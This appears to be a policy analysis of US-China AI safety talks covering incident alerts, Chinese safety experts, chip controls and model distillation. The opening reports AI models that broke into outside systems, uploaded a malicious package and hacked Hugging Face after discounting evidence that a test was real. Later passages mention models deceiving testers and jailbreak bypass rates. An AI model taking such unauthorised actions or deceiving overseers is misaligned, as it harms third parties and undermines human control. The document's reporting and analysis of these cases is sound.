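Between July and September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its models broke into outside systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) reports that the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. The models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in any of the four cases. Lim and Kok report a larger accident in July, when a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents hacked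 Hugging Face. EconoTimes describes another accident, in which an OpenAI model entered nonpublic parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics in June. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records.

Under a rule modeled on the nuclear convention, the malicious package would have required an alert because programmers anywhere, including in China, could have installed it before anyone removed it. The Hugging Face attack would probably have required one too, because Chinese developers distribute models through the platform and in the first hours nobody could rule out tampering. Anthropic's other cases would have required an alert only if the affected systems were in China or important to it. Otherwise, the two sides could have discussed them at a routine meeting. In the Medicare case, Australia needed the warning, so a channel between Washington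 and Beijing would not have helped.

An alert about Hugging Face would have let Chinese developers check their models and accounts sooner. It would also have revealed something to Beijing about the abilities of American systems, perhaps including models that were not yet public. Washington would have benefited mainly because Chinese investigators who traced the activity to American computers would have been less likely to mistake it for an intelligence operation. Washington could also have cited the alert as a precedent when demanding the same warning from Beijing. But it would have had to admit an embarrassing failure at a leading American company, which Chinese media could have exploited.

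By replying with what its networks had detected, China would also have revealed how well it monitors them. Beijing would have more to lose later, when a Chinese laboratory had an accident of its own and the government had to report it to a rival. Neither government has shown that it would share damaging news that was still secret.

The companies eventually disclosed all these cases publicly, so Chinese officials learned the basic facts without a channel. With an alert, they would have learned them sooner and received an official assurance that no government was behind the break-ins. The gain is modest when an agent has stolen nothing important, but it could be large if an agent entered a power grid or a military network during a crisis. The Center for American Progress recommended opening the September talks with a technical briefing on the Hugging Face attack. The briefing would still be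 a good exercise for the channel's staff, because most of the facts are public and each side could practice the questions it would ask in an emergency.

### When Beijing does not answer

China has left earlier crisis lines unanswered. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin tried to reach his counterpart on the Defense Telephone Link, which the two militaries had set up for such crises. Kimmel recounts that the Chinese military did not connect the call. Lim and Kok give an example from 1999, when US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake.

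An alert would need less cooperation than those calls did. Austin wanted a conversation, and China could show its anger by refusing one. A written warning can be useful even if nobody replies, as long as someone reads it and passes it to the people who protect the networks. Beijing would also have a practical reason to read a warning about a danger to Chinese systems. It may have seen no such reason to take a call about a balloon that the Americans had already shot down. Sun similarly says that the channel requires an acknowledgment of shared vulnerabilities but no strategic trust.

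This answers only part of the objection. Without a reply, the sender can't know whether the receiver understands or believes the message, which would matter most if the receiver were considering retaliation. Regular meetings may not solve the problem either. Godek and Elmgren model their forum on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers meet to discuss safety at sea, and consider it proof that such contacts can last. But China canceled these meetings in August 2022, after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, and they did not resume until 2024.

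Washington therefore needs procedures for protecting its networks and assessing an attack that work without a Chinese reply, and it should send a warning even when it expects no answer. The channel would also be more dependable if technical staff used it for routine messages, because refusing to answer would then disrupt normal work as well as snub a minister. If each side had to acknowledge a daily test message, Washington would at least learn within a day that Beijing had stopped responding.

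## Chinese AI safety experts and their influence in Beijing

A working group on AI testing or an office handling incident alerts would need Chinese staff who understand frontier models. Many likely candidates work with a small circle of scientists and policy specialists who have met American colleagues for years at WAIC and in unofficial dialogues. Some Americans hope these experts can pass warnings about dangerous AI to China's leaders, while others suspect they mostly tell foreigners what Beijing wants them to hear.

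### Seven experts and their posts

Andrew Yao is the most eminent scientist in the group and China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest honor in computer science. He heads the College of AI at Tsinghua University in Beijing and an older institute there that supplies leading AI start-ups with talent. According to *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), Xi has praised Yao's scientific work in a public letter. Yao is also one of the group's bluntest members. At WAIC in 2024 he compared AI to a new species far more powerful than people, and said that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated".

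Zeng Yi directs the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, a municipal body that appears to test Chinese models. He was a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences for many years, though a report he co-led in November 2026 lists him at Renmin University. He sits on a national expert committee on AI governance and served on the UN's AI advisory body. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute memo *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes his 2023 warning to the UN Security Council that AI might cause human extinction. Zeng also signed the 2023 open letter asking developers to pause giant AI experiments.

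Zhou Bowen runs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a government-supported institute that builds large models and tests its own and other developers' models. He is known for the "45-degree law", which holds that safety should improve at the same rate as capability, as on the diagonal of a graph of the two. Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, matters mainly because he briefed the Politburo, the Communist Party's top 24 officials, in April 2025. He had said nothing in public about the safety of frontier AI before 2025.

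The other three work on policy and diplomacy. Xue Lan heads Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance and advises China's cabinet from outside the government. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, leads Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, and Xiao Qian is the center's deputy director. For years, the center has held talks with American think tanks on AI and national security.

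He Lifeng, rather than any of the seven, leads the official dialogue. Their official posts are advisory, except at the Beijing institute and the Shanghai laboratory, where Zeng and Zhou have their own staff and computers.

### How CnAISDA is built

Most of the seven are connected to CnAISDA, which launched at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. Tsinghua's governance institute names eight founders, including Tsinghua and Peking universities and four research institutes: the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation. The other two, the China Center for Information Industry Development and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), have close ties to the industry ministry.

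Unlike CAISI, a single government office whose own staff test models, CnAISDA is a network, and is called one in Chinese. In 2025 it had no staff or budget of its own, its website was only in English, and its address and telephone number were Tsinghua's. Britain's institute started with £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff. Several CnAISDA members test models, but the association mainly represents China abroad and advises the government.

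The arrangement reflects how CnAISDA came about. Singer and colleagues recount that during 2024, several groups in Beijing and Shanghai seemed to be competing to become China's AI safety institute, and websites appeared claiming to represent one. Zeng announced a safety network in June and showed a slide about a similar one at the United Nations in September. By backing a coalition, the government avoided choosing among the groups and creating an agency that could delay a Chinese company's product.

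The group's name is also a compromise, with "safety" before "development" in English and after it in Chinese. Singer and colleagues suggest that the founders wanted to emphasize safety to foreigners and development at home.

CnAISDA is useful to American officials as a first point of contact. If CAISI wanted to compare test results, it would have to work with a member that runs tests, such as the Shanghai laboratory or CAICT. It would also have to check each member, because Washington put one of them, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, on a trade blacklist in March 2025.

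### Researcher, adviser and envoy

These experts publish research that others can check, and they advise Chinese officials, usually in private. They also serve as unofficial envoys who explain Chinese thinking to foreigners and report back on what they hear, but they cannot make commitments on anyone's behalf.

Xue Lan co-authored a 2024 article in *Science* with Andrew Yao and many Western scientists that warned of an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI. He has also worked on less alarming subjects. At WAIC 2026 he presented a draft World AI Capacity Index, according to Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance.

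Xue chaired the science ministry's expert committee on AI governance when it published ethical norms in 2021. One norm was to ensure that AI is always under human control. The Carnegie Endowment calls this the first hint that concerns about advanced AI were entering Chinese policy. It adds that the norms were soft law from one ministry and did not necessarily reflect the leadership's views.

As an envoy, Xue has signed joint statements with Western scientists and, in April 2026, joined Zeng on a panel with Senator Bernie Sanders.

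An American who meets Xue would benefit from working out which role he is speaking in. If he says that models have deceived their testers, he is reporting research that the American can look up. If he says that a ministry is worried about this, he may be passing on valuable information that no outsider can confirm. If he says that China is ready to cooperate, he is repeating a position that Beijing is happy for foreigners to hear and that commits it to nothing until officials act on it.

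The others combine these roles to different degrees. Zhou is mostly a researcher, while Fu and Xiao are mostly envoys. Zheng is important for serving as an adviser on one occasion.

### Commitments, tests and a joint statement in 2025

CnAISDA held its first big public event at WAIC 2025, a session on development and safety where an official confirmed that it had government support. The most concrete result was a new version of the safety commitments that 17 Chinese companies had signed in December 2024, which included setting up safety teams and testing their models. The new version added promises to take part in international dialogue and to assess the misuse of AI in high-risk situations more thoroughly. But it dropped the references to AI agents and robots, and did not define the "frontier" risks that companies should prevent.

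Concordia AI counted five new signatories, including the telecommunications company ZTE, but found the published examples of how companies carried out the commitments too generic to reveal much. AI Frontiers noted that DeepSeek, which had signed the original version, was missing from the second round. It also reported that none of the Chinese companies that signed a similar international pledge at the 2024 Seoul summit had fulfilled it. Western companies' compliance was also patchy.

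The Shanghai Consensus, which scientists adopted the same week, is much more direct. Yao, Xue and Fu signed it, as did researchers from Zhou's laboratory and Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of the Chinese AI company StepFun. Earlier statements from the same series of dialogues had treated the worst dangers as mostly in the future. This one says that some existing systems already show the "capability and propensity" to undermine their creators' efforts to control them. Besides testing and red lines, the signatories asked for investment in AI that is safe by design, so that developers would not have to rely on safeguards added to a finished model.

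Zhou's laboratory also published a framework for managing severe risks, written with Concordia AI, and used it to test 18 leading models. The framework covers seven dangers, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, deception of human overseers and self-replication. For each danger, it sets a yellow line as an early warning and a red line beyond which a developer should suspend work on the model or its release. No model crossed a red line in the first round, but most crossed the yellow line for persuasion and manipulation. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, February 2026), which Zhou co-authored, updated the analysis.

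The laboratory ran some of its tests with software from Britain's AI safety institute, so foreign specialists can repeat them more easily than most Chinese safety research. This makes those tests a good subject for a first technical exchange.

### Findings and proposals in 2026

*Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026), from Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, briefly describes a private discussion that CnAISDA held at WAIC 2026. Yao divided the dangers into misuse, loss of control over systems that work on long tasks, and "cognitive erosion", presumably the weakening of people's own thinking as they rely on AI. He said trust should come from open methods and reproducible tests. A researcher from the Shanghai laboratory presented a model for rating how mature a developer's safety practices are.

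More than 70 people took part, including science officials from foreign embassies and members of "WAIC delegations" from the United States and other countries. It is unclear from the account whether the Americans worked for their government. If any did, US officials attended, without publicity, the kind of meeting that best suits CAISI.

Zhou gave a talk on how to test models and agents, including their use of tools, throughout development. Paul Triolo, writing in the collection by Graylin and colleagues, sees a division of labor between Shanghai, which is building the technical infrastructure for testing, and Beijing, where Xue's and Zeng's institutes work out which risks to test for and how to set international standards. He considers it a weakness that nobody has combined these efforts into a trusted national evaluator.

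Brian Tse, who heads Concordia AI, told the Shanghai-based news site Sixth Tone that he had seen more discussion in China of cybersecurity and the protection of critical infrastructure. Chinese regulators already take both subjects seriously.

Concordia AI tracks models from 15 Chinese and foreign developers for cyber, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks. Its first results, *10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*, showed risk rising sharply in all four areas over a year. According to a headline in its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, safeguards against misuse had improved by May 2026, but safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August Concordia AI reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold.

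Chinese researchers, including staff from Alibaba and Huawei, also took part in the Singapore Consensus research agenda of 2026. In one respect, the company staff matter more than additional professors would, because their employers build the models and are the ones that would have to use the methods. But the document sets research priorities that no company has to follow.

The World Internet Conference, which the Cyberspace Administration runs, published the year's fullest Chinese-led statement, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), in November. Zeng, who co-chairs the conference's AI committee, led the work with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge. He had presented a draft outline to more than 50 experts in March, according to the World Internet Conference (2026). Contributors came from Huawei, Baidu, Alibaba, MiniMax, CAICT, the British Standards Institution and SaferAI,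 a French safety organization.

The writers sort the dangers of frontier AI into five groups. They consider three the most pressing now: crime and other misuse, false information, and failures in critical systems such as finance and health care. The fourth, harm to jobs, education and people's judgment, builds up more slowly. They put catastrophic risks last because the evidence is mainly tests and expert opinion, although they cite the 2026 break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models as documented cases of AI crossing the boundaries of a test.

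They still take the last group seriously. They write that humanity has no rigorous scientific guarantee of being able to control artificial superintelligence. They argue that developers should be cautious about research that could lead to it "until adequate safety and controllability have been established". For dangers that could be widespread and hard to reverse, they want tests before release, capability thresholds set in advance, and a way for people to take over or shut a system down.

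The second half examines how well prepared 24 countries are, using 22 indicators and public information up to the end of August 2026. About two-thirds have fairly stable arrangements for setting standards, but only about a fifth have them for limiting what a deployed system may do, and fewer than 30 percent have a stable way to report incidents and share near misses. The paper therefore recommends comparable safety tests, shared incident reports and joint exercises across borders. An alert channel between Washington and Beijing would be one small step in that direction.

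The study leaves out military AI and warns against treating its results as a ranking. Both choices made it easier for so many companies and state bodies to put their names to it, but the first means the study can't be used to judge Chinese thinking on military errors.

### How far the leadership has adopted their concerns

The argument that these experts can influence policy relies largely on leaders' statements since 2024. In July 2024 the party's Third Plenum, a meeting that sets economic and social policy for five years, called for a system to supervise AI safety. In January 2025 Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned in Davos that reckless competition in AI could become a "gray rhino", a large and obvious danger that people ignore.

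Three months later, Zheng briefed a closed Politburo study session, which Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20* describes as the first dedicated to AI since 2018. The official summary included the phrase "unprecedented risks and challenges" and a call for systems for technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. Almost the same list appeared 15 months later, in July 2026, in Xi's keynote and in the chair's statement that Jiemian published.

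It is unclear how much Zheng influenced the leadership's views on AI safety. The party had already asked for safety supervision nine months before he briefed the Politburo, and its staff decide who lectures, so they may have picked him to explain a concern the leaders already had. After the briefing, at WAIC 2025, he warned that once AI controls its own training, its progress could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control". Nobody outside the room knows whether he told the Politburo the same thing, and he could even have learned at the briefing that the subject was welcome.

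Xue's committee has a better claim to influence, at least on timing, because its norm that AI should always remain under human control predates Xi's use of the phrase at WAIC by five years. Yet Rebecca Arcesati points out in the DigiChina collection that "controllability" has been a constant theme of Chinese AI policy, so the committee may have been adapting official language. The newer term is "loss of control", which Xi used about future technologies in general at a Politburo session in January 2026 and about AI specifically in July. Yao, Zeng and Xue had been warning about loss of control for years, and few other people in China had both the standing and the foreign contacts to make the idea respectable. They probably had some influence, though no public document shows it.

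The creation of CnAISDA is firmer evidence of the experts' influence. Its founders wanted a Chinese counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes, and they set one up with government support within 15 months of those institutes' announcement. They persuaded officials to give them a platform but gained no power over Chinese companies. Singer and colleagues think the government backed CnAISDA mostly because it wanted a place in international discussions.

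There is stronger evidence that the leadership puts development first. In 2023, with the economy weak after the COVID lockdowns, regulators softened their draft rules on generative AI, and the final text gave development and safety equal weight. Soon after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, its chief executive met Li Qiang and Xi. None of the safety experts has received comparable public attention for a warning.

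Lower-level documents contain little about loss of control. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, in late 2025 a major state-affiliated think tank accepted that very advanced AI could escape human control but ranked this a medium-to-low priority because it thought it unlikely in the near term. The same think tank tested coding models and found that most lacked adequate safeguards against use in cyberattacks. A new standard on AI emergencies set out response procedures but mentioned frontier risks only briefly, according to *AI Safety in China #23*.

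These judgments are understandable, since a government that expects fraud and cyberattacks this year and a loss of control much later will naturally spend more on fraud and cyberattacks. The November report that Zeng co-led ranks the dangers in much the same way. But the 2026 break-ins make "unlikely in the near term" harder to defend, at least for agents that escape a test environment, and Chinese officials appear to have noticed. In September 2026, Concordia AI reported in its newsletter that the AI regulator had drawn attention to loss of control and biological risks. That month, the national cybersecurity standards committee issued the third version of its AI safety framework, which has a separate part on agents.

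China still has no rule that would require an AI developer to give something up. Xiaomeng Lu writes in the DigiChina collection that China still imposes only modest requirements on the underlying models, as opposed to the products built on them. Kendra Schaefer expects Xi's speech to lead to more testing of capabilities before release. If regulators begin to require such tests and can delay models that fail, that would be much better evidence than another speech. The newsletter mentions a staged release of the Chinese model GLM-5.3 in September, which could be an early case of restraint, but no public evidence connects it with the experts or with a government order.

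China's leaders take AI safety seriously enough to discuss it at the highest level and to support institutions that study it. They have not yet shown that they would slow a leading Chinese company to reduce a catastrophic risk. Washington also relies heavily on voluntary testing.

### Whether state ties make them mouthpieces

Skeptics say it is a mistake to look for the experts' influence on the state, because the experts work for it. McGuire's *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* predicted before the May 2026 summit that Beijing would not negotiate in good faith on AI safety. If he is right, friendly scientists could help China look cooperative while its officials concede nothing. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) adds that official Chinese standards issued "in the name of 'AI safety'" also help the party control information, and that companies knew this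 when they signed the safety commitments.

Some of the experts' work fits this description. *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* (Xiao 2026), published on the eve of the summit, argues that Washington needs "a shift in mindset" and that China has repeatedly shown its openness to dialogue. It does not call for any change from Beijing. In an op-ed about CnAISDA's launch, Fu defended open models against the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's warning that releasing very capable ones could be catastrophic. She argued that openness makes problems easier to find. Many researchers agree with her, but the position also suits Chinese companies, which lead in open models.

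The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), an earlier report from Zeng's program, criticizes "some countries" for export controls and a zero-sum mindset, and calls for a governance system centered on the United Nations. These positions are all Chinese government policy. CnAISDA's founding document also lists the manipulation of public opinion among the misuses that countries should fight. A censor would interpret that phrase very differently from a specialist in election security.

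The timing of the experts' warnings is the best evidence that they are not government mouthpieces. Zeng spoke of extinction at the United Nations three years before Xi mentioned loss of control over AI, and Yao predicted humanity's elimination at an event in Shanghai two years before Xi's remark. Zeng has also supported a pause in AI experiments, which has never been Chinese policy. The Shanghai Consensus calls for Chinese developers to prove that their models are safe and report dangerous ones to the authorities, which Chinese law did not clearly require.

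China's ambassador also used strong language at the UN Security Council in 2023, saying that AI must not become a "runaway wild horse" and that people must be able to press a stop button. Officials were therefore already speaking publicly about the risk, but the scientists went further and gave technical reasons for their warnings.

The experts seem to be sincere in their concerns and to express them within limits. They can warn about the technology as strongly as they like and report poor results for Chinese models. But they rarely criticize their own government's policy in front of foreigners, and when they discuss politics, they tend to blame Washington. An American can therefore trust a good deal of what Yao says about deception by AI models, and much less of what Xiao says about who is to blame for the lack of cooperation.

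An expert who only relays Beijing's position can still be informative. In a May 2026 article, Xiao suggested stronger channels for reporting major AI incidents and joint discussions on testing. By November the two governments had agreed on the reporting channels, and Bessent was promising the testing discussions. Xiao may have helped persuade officials in Beijing, or may simply have known what they would accept. Either way, an American who had read the article carefully would have had a good idea of the agenda four months before the New York talks.

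### What independence would look like, and how much it matters

An independent expert could publish damaging results about a named Chinese model in both Chinese and English, and could openly oppose a government policy without losing their job. They would not depend on money from the companies or officials they examine. By these standards, the Chinese experts have some technical independence but little political independence.

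Triolo describes Zhou's laboratory as a developer of frontier models, a government-supported research institution, a commercial operation and a possible judge of its competitors' models, all at once. He finds little public evidence that it could demand access to an unreleased model from Alibaba or DeepSeek, or that a bad test result would affect the regulator's decision. Its experience of building models makes it good at testing them, but also gives rivals a reason to keep their models away from it.

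Concordia AI comes closer to an outside evaluator, since it publishes comparisons of Chinese and foreign models and is not a government institute. But it works in Beijing, cooperates with the Shanghai laboratory and hosts forums at WAIC, so it too has relationships with officials to protect. American experts face such pressures as well, because CAISI's specialists work for the Commerce Department and company researchers work for businesses that sell products.

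Xue and Fu are valuable intermediaries in an official dialogue because of their ties to the state. Asia Society argues that the two sides need institutions that can evaluate models and "speak with enough authority to sustain agreements". An expert whom no ministry consults could give an honest opinion of a Chinese model, but could not find out what the Cyberspace Administration would accept, deliver an American proposal to it, or arrange for a Chinese laboratory to run a joint test.

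The same ties are a drawback when the two sides have to establish facts. If a Chinese delegation says that a model cannot help anyone make a biological weapon, Washington should be able to check the claim without relying on the scientist's reputation. It could ask for the test method and have CAISI repeat the test on the open version of the model, if there is one. The Chinese side should be able to check American claims in the same way, though this would be harder because the leading American models are closed.

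A sensible Chinese team for the dialogue would therefore include officials with instructions and engineers from institutions that run tests, with people like Xue to help the two groups understand each other. Independent researchers could review both sides' methods. It is impossible to know in advance whether Beijing would let its engineers speak frankly, but Washington could learn a lot by first asking about a Chinese model's publicly known failures.

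## Chips, model copying and whether to trade them for safety commitments

Even a well-chosen Chinese team would probably bring up American chip controls, as the delegation in Geneva did in 2024. Some Americans see this as an opportunity to offer China more chips in return for commitments on AI safety. Diplomats call this approach linkage, because progress on one issue depends on concessions on another. The term became famous under President Nixon, whose adviser Henry Kissinger tied arms control talks with the Soviet Union to its behavior elsewhere, including in Vietnam.

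### Why chips keep coming up

Chinese officials bring up the export controls because few American policies hurt China's AI companies as much. In a spring 2026 interview with The Wire China, Sebastian Mallaby, a financial journalist and fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, said that Chinese companies cannot buy the best chips or the machines to make them, and that people with US connections may not advise them on running chip clusters. He thinks anyone subject to these rules would see them as aggression. In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, a former Biden administration official recalls that Beijing first gave the American request for AI talks "a cold shoulder", partly because of the controls.

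Washington has tried to keep chips out of the talks because it justifies its export controls on national security grounds. If it traded those controls for concessions, it would struggle to persuade the Netherlands and Japan, which make much of the world's chipmaking equipment, to maintain their own.

But the US has already used export controls to bargain over other things. In September 2025 the Commerce Department extended its trade restrictions to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms. China responded with sweeping controls on rare earths, which manufacturers need for electronics and weapons. After Trump and Xi met in South Korea that October, both governments suspended their measures for a year. That bargain worked because each side could quickly hurt the other and then stop. A Chinese safety commitment is harder to value, because Beijing would be promising to take care and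 the benefit to Washington would mainly be accidents that did not happen.

### The proposed exchange

Mallaby made the best-known case for a trade in a *New York Times* article in April 2026. He had supported the chip controls in 2023 but changed his mind after an eight-day book tour in China, where he had about 30 conversations about AI and people raised safety unprompted. He admits that this was not a survey, and his translator warned him that the Communist Party had little interest in anything but accelerating AI development.

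He would keep the chip controls in place when talks began, and would consider loosening or removing them only if an agreement needed a "sweetener". In return, both governments would review models before release, much as the US Food and Drug Administration reviews medicines. Chinese developers would also stop publishing their most powerful models' weights, the numbers that let anyone run and modify a model. He expects other countries to go along, because none can supply all of its own AI technology. His main aim, like Bessent's stated aim in May, is to keep powerful AI away from criminals and terrorists.

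Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, who co-wrote the study of how CnAISDA came about, opposes any such deal. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026), he writes that Washington should reject it, as it did in 2024, and that a grand bargain to end the AI competition is neither realistic nor desirable. He says little about the deal's terms, which others criticize in more detail. He mainly argues that the two countries have a better option. Both face extreme risks that neither can contain alone, so they have reason to compare testing methods without either side making concessions in return. He wants American developers to advise the government on what it could safely share.

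### How much the controls still slow China

Mallaby says the controls slow China "a bit" and puts its developers about six months behind, so he thinks Washington would give up little by trading them away. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy memo released on the day Trump and Xi met in Beijing, draws the opposite conclusion from a similar estimate. Anthropic believes that American models are at least several months ahead, and that the gap is small only because Chinese developers get around the controls.

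The memo gives several examples. US prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China. The Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models on restricted chips in Southeast Asian data centers. Chinese developers also distill American models. Without these workarounds, they would depend much more on domestic chips. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei's total output in 2026 will have only 4 percent of the computing power of Nvidia's. Anthropic thinks closing the loopholes could give the US a lead of 12 to 24 months. McGuire, who worked on the controls in the Biden White House, told Mallaby that the chip shortage will hurt China more as AI needs more computing power.

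Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it has a commercial interest here. But it quotes an executive of a large Chinese cloud company who called the effect of supplying restricted American chips "huge, really huge". The forecast's weak point is its assumption that enforcement will work much better than it has since 2022.

People's Daily Online's *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026) cites Stanford University's finding that the leading American model was 2.7 percent ahead in the Arena ratings in March. These ratings are a common measure of the gap between American and Chinese models, but they record which answers users prefer, so they are little help in judging whether a model can hack into a bank.

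A six-month delay can also matter a lot. In April, Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model to selected partners, and Firefox's developers used it to fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. If someone had published the weights of an equally capable model that month, attackers could have searched for the same bugs. Mallaby undervalues this delay, though he is right that the controls have not kept powerful AI from China.

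### What a Chinese promise would be worth

Some people call Beijing untrustworthy. Mallaby replies that the US made nuclear agreements with the Soviet Union even though Nikita Khrushchev had stationed missiles in Cuba. That precedent is a good reason to negotiate with a rival, but the main agreements to limit missiles did not depend on trust, because each side could count the other's launch sites from satellites. Jack Goldsmith of Harvard Law School argued in a debate with Mallaby that an AI treaty would have trouble defining what it forbids, because the same AI can serve good and bad purposes, whereas a nuclear weapon is easy to recognize.

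How well Washington could check a promise depends on what Beijing promised. If Chinese developers agreed to stop publishing model weights, anyone could see whether they had. Washington could partly check a promise of better safeguards. According to Anthropic, CAISI found that a version of DeepSeek's R1 complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests under a common method of bypassing safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American reference models. CAISI could repeat that test after an agreement, but it could not find out whether a laboratory had tested a model it kept for its own use or gave to the military.

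Mallaby's two demands also work against each other. American testers can examine Chinese models independently because the weights are public, and would lose that access if developers stopped publishing them.

The US also probably wouldn't need to trade anything for this. In a conversation with Mallaby, one Chinese chief executive was unsure how much longer the company could keep its models open. Mallaby expects Beijing to restrict a Chinese equivalent of Mythos to protect stability at home. Asked whether that made safety talks unnecessary, he said China might still let companies release open versions abroad, where they would disrupt Western networks. That would be risky, because people in China could obtain the same files. Washington would still benefit from a firm commitment, but it should not concede much for something Beijing may do anyway.

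### Whether Washington could take the chips back

The US government can reimpose an export control quickly, but it cannot recover chips that Chinese companies have already installed. Those chips would work for years, and the models trained on them would remain. Beijing could repeal its safety rules or just enforce them less.

Negotiators could limit this risk by licensing chips in small batches, each after China completes an agreed step. They could also let Chinese companies rent chips in data centers outside China, where the operator can cut off a customer immediately, though the customer would keep any model it had finished training.

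American policy went the other way in 2026. In January the administration approved limited sales to China of the H200, one of Nvidia's most powerful chips, and in November it restricted renting, even though a rental is easier to stop than a sale is to undo. There is no sign that it asked for a safety commitment in return for the H200s, so it now has less to offer in exchange for one.

What remains may not be enough for Beijing. In 2025 Chinese regulators discouraged large companies from buying chips Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, partly to help domestic chipmakers. In a serious bargain, China would probably ask for newer designs such as Nvidia's B30A. Washington had not agreed to loosen controls on the B30A, according to Domino Theory, a news site about Taiwan and its region.

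On balance, the trade that Mallaby outlines would be a poor one for Washington, which would permanently hand over equipment in return for promises that it could only partly check and that China has its own reasons to keep. A small exchange based on rented computing power would be easier to defend, but neither government is known to have proposed one.

### Whether tighter controls make talks harder

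Paul Triolo opposes Anthropic's plan for a different reason. In his reply to the memo, quoted in Domino Theory, he says Anthropic does not explain how deeper engagement on safety could survive "sharper competitive denial". He adds that publicly blaming Chinese progress on loopholes, illicit extraction and authoritarian ambition "will make technical safety dialogue harder, not easier". Part of his objection is to the language, not the controls. Washington could close a loophole without saying that Chinese engineers owe their success to theft, and it would lose nothing by leaving that out.

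Anthropic argues that talks go best when the US has a large lead. If the two countries were level, it says, companies in both would release models with less testing, and both governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. Bessent made a similar point in May, telling CNBC that the discussions would be different if China were as far ahead as the US was. McGuire wants narrow safety talks alongside tighter controls, so that Washington can settle on its own rules first and then press Beijing to adopt them.

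A US lead in AI may well be useful, but it does not guarantee that Beijing will talk seriously. The US had both a lead and strict export controls when the two sides met in Geneva, and the meeting produced no agreement. Developers would also have to choose to spend the time a lead gives them on safety work, and American companies are racing each other as well as China.

It is hard to judge how an American lead in AI affects Chinese thinking. Anthropic quotes a Chinese cybersecurity analyst who compared Mythos to a Gatling gun and China's own tools to swords that it was still sharpening. Someone who sees the gap that way might want an agreement, or might want China to build a similar model. The former official in ChinaTalk links Mythos to the administration's decision to take dangerous capabilities more seriously, which helps explain why the Americans wanted talks but doesn't explain why the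 Chinese agreed to them.

### The dispute over model copying

Distillation became a government matter in April 2026, when the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued a memo about it. Fortune (2026) reports that the memo called alleged Chinese distillation efforts "unacceptable". According to Anthropic, Chinese laboratories open thousands of fraudulent accounts to get around access limits and collect a model's answers in bulk. In June, Anthropic made new allegations against Alibaba.

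The law on distillation is less clear than the accusations suggest. Anthropic itself asks Congress to clarify that distillation attacks are illegal. Mallaby says that China is taking American intellectual property, but he is not sure that distillation counts as stealing.

The dispute affects safety in at least two ways. A developer who copies a model's answers can leave out the refusals, and so reproduce the model's abilities without its safeguards. American companies that believe a Chinese laboratory has copied their products will also be reluctant to let their engineers discuss testing with its staff.

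The governments planned talks despite US allegations of model copying. Bessent said on 21 July that the administration was finding evidence that Chinese models were built on American ones, Asia Times reports. Reuters revealed the plan for the September talks the same day.

### The November chip rule

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) filed the year's main new chip rule on 16 November, and it took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Bessent runs the Treasury, so he evidently has more influence over chip policy than Commerce's formal responsibility for the controls suggests.

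The rule targets the rental of computing power. It does so by regulating chip sales, because US export law covered the sale of chips but not remote access to them, as Anthropic had pointed out in May. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the American law firm Morrison Foerster, exporters need a license if they know that advanced chips will go to a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

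"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. An Nvidia H100 is rated at about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. Chips at different sites are counted together if the sites work as one system.

The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for many American-owned users. Data centers that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a license or "face future export restrictions". Systems used by online retailers and social media companies are exempt, according to a Reuters report in The Korea Times, *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026).

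The rule loosened controls in one respect by formally rescinding most of the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the Trump administration had never enforced. The rescinded provisions included a control on exporting the weights of certain AI models.

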